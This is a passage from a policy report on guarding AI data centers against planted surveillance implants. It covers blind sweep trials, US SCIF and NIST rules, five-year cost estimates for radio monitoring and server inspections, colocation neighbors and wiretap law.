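Supporters and skeptics of physical search could settle much of their dispute with a blind trial. An independent team would hide dummy implants in a working hall, leaving some trials with none, and a sweep team would have a fixed time to search. Skeptics would probably want the implants to be of types the searchers had never seen. If the searchers found 29 out of 29, skeptics could be 95 percent confident that the detection rate for such implants was at least 90 percent. Supporters could reasonably ask for separate scores for servers and for the rest of the building, since a team that missed implants in servers might still find them in walls and offices.

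A sweep that finds nothing in a real hall should persuade neither side, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. La-Vey (2014) argues that sweep teams must assume they can find only what they know about and can confidently detect.

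## What the rules require and what a program would cost

US rules on TSCM protect classified information, so a private AI company comes under them only if it handles such information for the government. Otherwise it decides for itself how much searching and monitoring to pay for.

### Rules for classified rooms

Intelligence Community Directive 702 (2008) requires US intelligence agencies and associated contractors to run technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) programs for their facilities. Agencies assign teams according to risk, and the directive sets no interval between sweeps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security* (2010) likewise lets the heads of agencies with classified information decide whether they need TSCM or TEMPEST measures. An older rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *National Policy on Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (1998), limited TSCM inside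 the United States to cases with a reasonable showing of threat. The department removed its TSCM regulation from the federal code in 2018.

ODNI's Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets uniform security requirements for SCIFs, the rooms where agencies handle their most restricted intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) turns those requirements into building instructions, partly to protect against emanations.

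According to *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, a slightly later version of the specifications, officials inspect a SCIF before accrediting it and review it at least every five years. These are general security reviews and need not include a sweep. ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist* includes questions about whether a TSCM inspection has taken place and whether anyone corrected the problems it found. The first question can be answered "no", so some rooms presumably open without a TSCM inspection.

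Only teams that the US government runs or sponsors may carry out TSCM in a SCIF, though these teams can include contractors with approved training. The Air Force tells commanders not to hire commercial teams because doing so may compromise security. It describes TSCM as "manpower and resource-intensive" and reserves it for facilities that face a viable threat.

Emanations have separate rules. A Defense Department checklist, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), applies TEMPEST considerations to every overseas location but only to selected ones in the continental United States. An eavesdropper has to get fairly close, which is easier where a foreign government controls the surroundings. For the same reason, an AI company has more reason to worry about emanations at a site abroad than on a large, well-guarded campus at home.

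Some SCIF practices would cost a data center little if the builders planned for them. The specifications call for telecommunications cables to enter through a single opening where possible, each labeled with its purpose. Staff remove or ground unused wires, and disconnect, cap and label unused fibers. A searcher can then check a cable entry against a list and spot any extra fiber.

### Sweeps and the NIST baselines

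NIST's catalog of security controls includes one for sweeps, RA-6. The organization chooses where to sweep, how often, and which events should prompt an extra sweep, according to myctrl.tools' *RA-6 Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Survey*.

NIST also publishes three baselines, standard sets of controls for federal systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. UpGuard's vendor guide *RA-6* notes that none of them includes the control. The table compares the control with those on wireless devices and leakage.

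| Control | Subject | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| RA-6 | TSCM surveys | None |
| SI-4(14) | Wireless intrusion detection | High |
| AC-18 | Authorizing wireless access | Low, moderate and high |
| AC-18(3) | Disabling unneeded wireless networking | Moderate and high |
| AC-18(5) | Limiting how far the organization's own wireless signals reach | High |
| PE-19 | Leakage through emanations | None |
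| SC-31 | Analyzing covert channels | None |

An organization that follows the high baseline will therefore look for unauthorized Wi-Fi devices, but it does not have to look for transmitters that use a custom signal. It also does not have to estimate how much data could leave through a covert channel.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* states that its baselines do not assume the presence of insiders, classified information or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay hidden in a system for a long time). Organizations that face any of these will probably need additional controls. This includes an AI company that expects state attackers, so it should not treat the absence of RA-6 from the baselines as advice to skip sweeps.

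### Guidance written for AI data centers

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended that NIST work with other agencies, including the Defense Department, to write a security standard for AI data centers. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a first step. It doesn't mention sweeps, emanations or radio monitoring, but this is weak evidence of NIST's opinion on these topics because the draft also leaves the site perimeter, supply chain and personnel to a separate effort.

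The draft does discuss monitoring networks, users and access to models. It also mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, which is the network part of the case for capping leakage. The draft says there are no established standards for AI data center security yet.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of data centers that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. Its executive summary does not mention sweeps or radio monitoring. The foundation advises companies to start from NIST's high baseline and add controls where AI equipment requires them. That baseline includes wireless intrusion detection but not RA-6, which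 a company would have to add itself.

APC Tech's *Electromagnetic Security for Data Centres* reports that British operators are in a similar position, because none of the international standard ISO 27001, the European Union's NIS2 rules and guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre requires shielding. APC Tech sells shielding, so it benefits if readers find this alarming. The American foundation's similar finding makes the report more credible, but the lack of a requirement does not show that a particular data center needs shielding. CRFS's claims about the need for permanent receivers deserve the same caution, since they come from its product pages.

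### What full coverage would cost

This estimate is for a hypothetical 100-megawatt site with four halls of 250 racks each. The site has 10,000 servers, the same number as the hypothetical hall in earlier sections, and each draws 10 kilowatts. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, the computing equipment costs $4 billion. The estimate covers five years, the assumed life of the equipment.

Published prices for this work are scarce. An Air Force budget document for fiscal 2012 lists roughly $350,000 to $720,000 a year for TSCM equipment, but those figures are too old and too narrow to price a data center program. Prices and quantities below without a cited source are assumptions that an operator should replace with real quotes.

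**Receivers.** Thirty receivers per hall would put one within about 3 meters of most servers. Another 20 would cover the perimeter, offices, control rooms, network rooms and key storage. At $30,000 each, including installation, the 140 receivers would cost $4.2 million.

**Data.** If every receiver continuously recorded a 100 MHz band at four bytes per sample, together they would produce 56 gigabytes a second, or 4.8 petabytes a day. The operator could instead store the power at each frequency and save raw recordings only around alarms. With 400,000 one-byte readings per scan and ten scans a second, the receivers would produce about 48 terabytes a day. The estimate allows $1 million for computers and storage for 30 days of readings.

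**Software and sensors.** Adapting detection software to the halls would cost roughly $4.8 million, judging by Expedition Technology's 12-month contract for the last phase of SCISRS. Putting a $200 fast power sensor in every server would add $2 million.

**Alarm response.** A year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,800 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes five people. Two posts would allow one person to watch for alarms while the other investigates. Two engineers to maintain the baseline would bring the team to 12 people, costing $3 million a year at $250,000 each. At one error per million scores, the servers would produce about 14 false alarms a day, which would take seven hours to investigate. At ten times that error rate, investigations would take 72 hours a day, more than the 48 hours that two posts provide.

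**Sweeps.** Twice a year, a four-person team spends five days in each hall and ten days in the rest of the site. The team costs $10,000 a day, so its 60 days of work cost $600,000 a year.

Inspectors open 100 servers a month. Two people spend eight hours on each server at $150 an hour per person, which comes to $2.9 million a year. An X-ray machine and a shielded inspection room cost another $2 million up front.

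The cost of downtime depends on whether an inspection interrupts other servers. Spread over five years, the cost of the computing equipment is about $91,000 an hour for the whole site, or $9 per server. Taking 1,200 servers a year out of use for eight hours each therefore wastes about $88,000. If each inspection also stopped the whole site for ten minutes, the loss would be $18 million a year.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed server can set off a chain of failures that halts a weeks-long training run. An operator would need spare servers and software to switch to them smoothly. Their draft also reports that hardware in such facilities fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Inspectors could open machines that are already offline, although those machines would not be a random sample.

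The program costs about $57 million over five years if spares are available and annual maintenance is 15 percent of the initial spending. That is 1.4 percent of the price of the computing equipment. Without spares, the ten-minute stoppages would raise the program's cost to about $149 million, or 3.7 percent.

### Covering only the most sensitive rooms

A cheaper program would give full coverage only to key storage, network rooms, control rooms and offices. Those rooms and the perimeter would keep their 20 receivers. Each hall would get five, enough to detect phones and strong transmitters but probably not a faint implant. The operator would buy standard software for $1 million and spend $300,000 on computers and storage.

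Five people fill one post around the clock, and one engineer supports them. Twice a year, the sweep team spends ten days in the sensitive areas and one day in each hall. Inspectors open 200 sensitive machines and 100 ordinary servers a year, and only the sensitive machines get power sensors.

| Five-year cost, in millions of dollars | Full coverage | Sensitive rooms first |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers | 4.2 | 1.2 |
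| Detection software | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Computers and storage | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Server power sensors | 2.0 | Less than 0.1 |
| X-ray machine and inspection room | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Alarm staff and engineers | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Sweeps | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Server inspections | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Downtime, with spares | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Maintenance | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Total | About 57 | About 21 |
| Share of computing equipment | 1.4% | 0.5% |

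Labor accounts for more than half the cost of both programs, so cheaper receivers would not change the totals much. If every item's cost doubled, full coverage would still cost less than 3 percent of the price of the equipment. For comparison, MIRI's estimate for shielding and related parts on 1,000 racks was $4.4 million to $19 million, excluding guards and inspections.

Full coverage may not be worth buying, even though it costs little relative to the computers. It costs about $37 million more than the cheaper program. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the extra spending pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a theft over five years by at least 3.7 percentage points. Nobody can tell whether it would without detection rates from a working hall.

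The cheaper program also depends on where the keys are kept. An AI server needs access to a key to load encrypted weights, so malware on the server might leak the key without reaching the key storage room. The operator can more safely accept light monitoring in the halls if the accelerators keep their keys where the rest of the server cannot read them, as the SL5 draft requires. Otherwise, every AI server is a sensitive machine and most of the saving disappears.

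The cost is proportionally much higher for small operators. A company that rents 20 racks has $80 million of equipment, and staffing one post around the clock for five years costs $6.3 million, or 8 percent of the equipment's value. It might share a monitoring team with other tenants, but it would then have to trust people who also work for those tenants.

### Neighbors and contractors

The estimate assumes that one company controls the whole building, but many data centers use colocation, in which several companies rent space. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws.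 They describe how a neighbor could plant a device but cite no confirmed case of this happening in a data center.

Neighboring tenants make every kind of monitoring harder. A tenant cannot ban wireless devices in someone else's space, and a neighbor's equipment can change the radio baseline at any time. If the receivers trace a signal to a group of racks, some may belong to another company, and the tenant has no right to open those. A neighbor also has a legitimate reason to keep powered electronics within a few meters of the target, close enough to receive many of the covert signals described earlier.

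Intelligence agencies deal with this partly by finding out who their neighbors are. When the government does not control a whole building, ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* asks for the occupants of the same floor and the floors above and below, including any foreign nationals. AI companies may struggle to get that information. Shah and Feldman write that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, and that tenants take whatever space they can get because it is scarce.

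A company that cannot rent a whole building could at least rent a whole hall, or put its racks in a locked, shielded enclosure. A US rule from January 2025 would have required model weights to be stored on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead.

Contractors are a problem even in a building with one tenant. Shah and Feldman point out that short-term local workers often replace servers, and that a technician with regular access could swap an ordinary part for an altered one. SCIF rules require cleared staff to escort uncleared visitors at all times and keep a record of each visit for two years. Escorting 20 contractors a day at the example site, with one escort for every two, would cost $2.5 million a year at the same rate per person as the alarm staff. That would raise the annual cost of the cheaper program by about 60 percent.

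### What a company may lawfully monitor

US wiretap law generally forbids intentionally intercepting the contents of other people's electronic communications unless a party consents or another exception applies. An in-place monitoring system that measures only a signal's power, frequency and location does not need to intercept contents, so it carries less legal risk than one that decodes wireless traffic. The law exempts radio communications that the public can readily access, but in *Joffe v. Google* (2013) a federal appeals court held that this exemption did not cover data sent over unencrypted Wi-Fi networks.

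British law is stricter in one respect, because the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offense to use radio equipment, without lawful authority, to find out the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for someone else. Software that tries to identify whose phone is communicating could therefore raise a legal question even if it never records what the phone sends.

Government teams work under different rules from private companies. The Air Force recognizes that TSCM may pick up Americans' private communications without their consent. It requires consent from the official in charge of the facility, and Defense Department rules on intelligence work apply to both its sweep teams and its in-place monitors. Buying the same receiver does not give a private company the same authority. A company can ask employees and contractors to agree to monitoring, but their agreement does not cover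 neighboring tenants.

Blocking a suspicious signal can also break the law. In 2014 the hotel company Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after US regulators found that staff at one of its hotels had used a Wi-Fi monitoring system to disable guests' personal hotspots. A data center would be safer locating the device and sending someone to remove it.

### Few teams and little public evidence

Even a company with the money may struggle to find qualified people. The Air Force cannot sweep every facility that handles classified information, and its specialists need a Top Secret clearance, special training and certification. The Air Force takes requests from military units and other government bodies, so an AI company protecting only its own secrets would normally have to hire a commercial team. Full coverage of a site like the one in the example takes 60 days a year, so a team that worked 200 days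 a year could cover three such sites. The cheaper program takes 28 days, so the same team could serve seven.

Buyers also have little evidence for comparing teams or instruments. IARPA has not published the detection rates from its test beds. Air Force commanders cannot pass on a sweep report without permission, and any excerpt they share to get a weakness fixed must not reveal that a sweep found it. This secrecy makes it harder for adversaries to learn what the teams can detect, but it prevents an AI company from checking a vendor's claims against the government's experience. Before signing a long contract, a company could pay each bidder to do a small blind trial like those described earlier.
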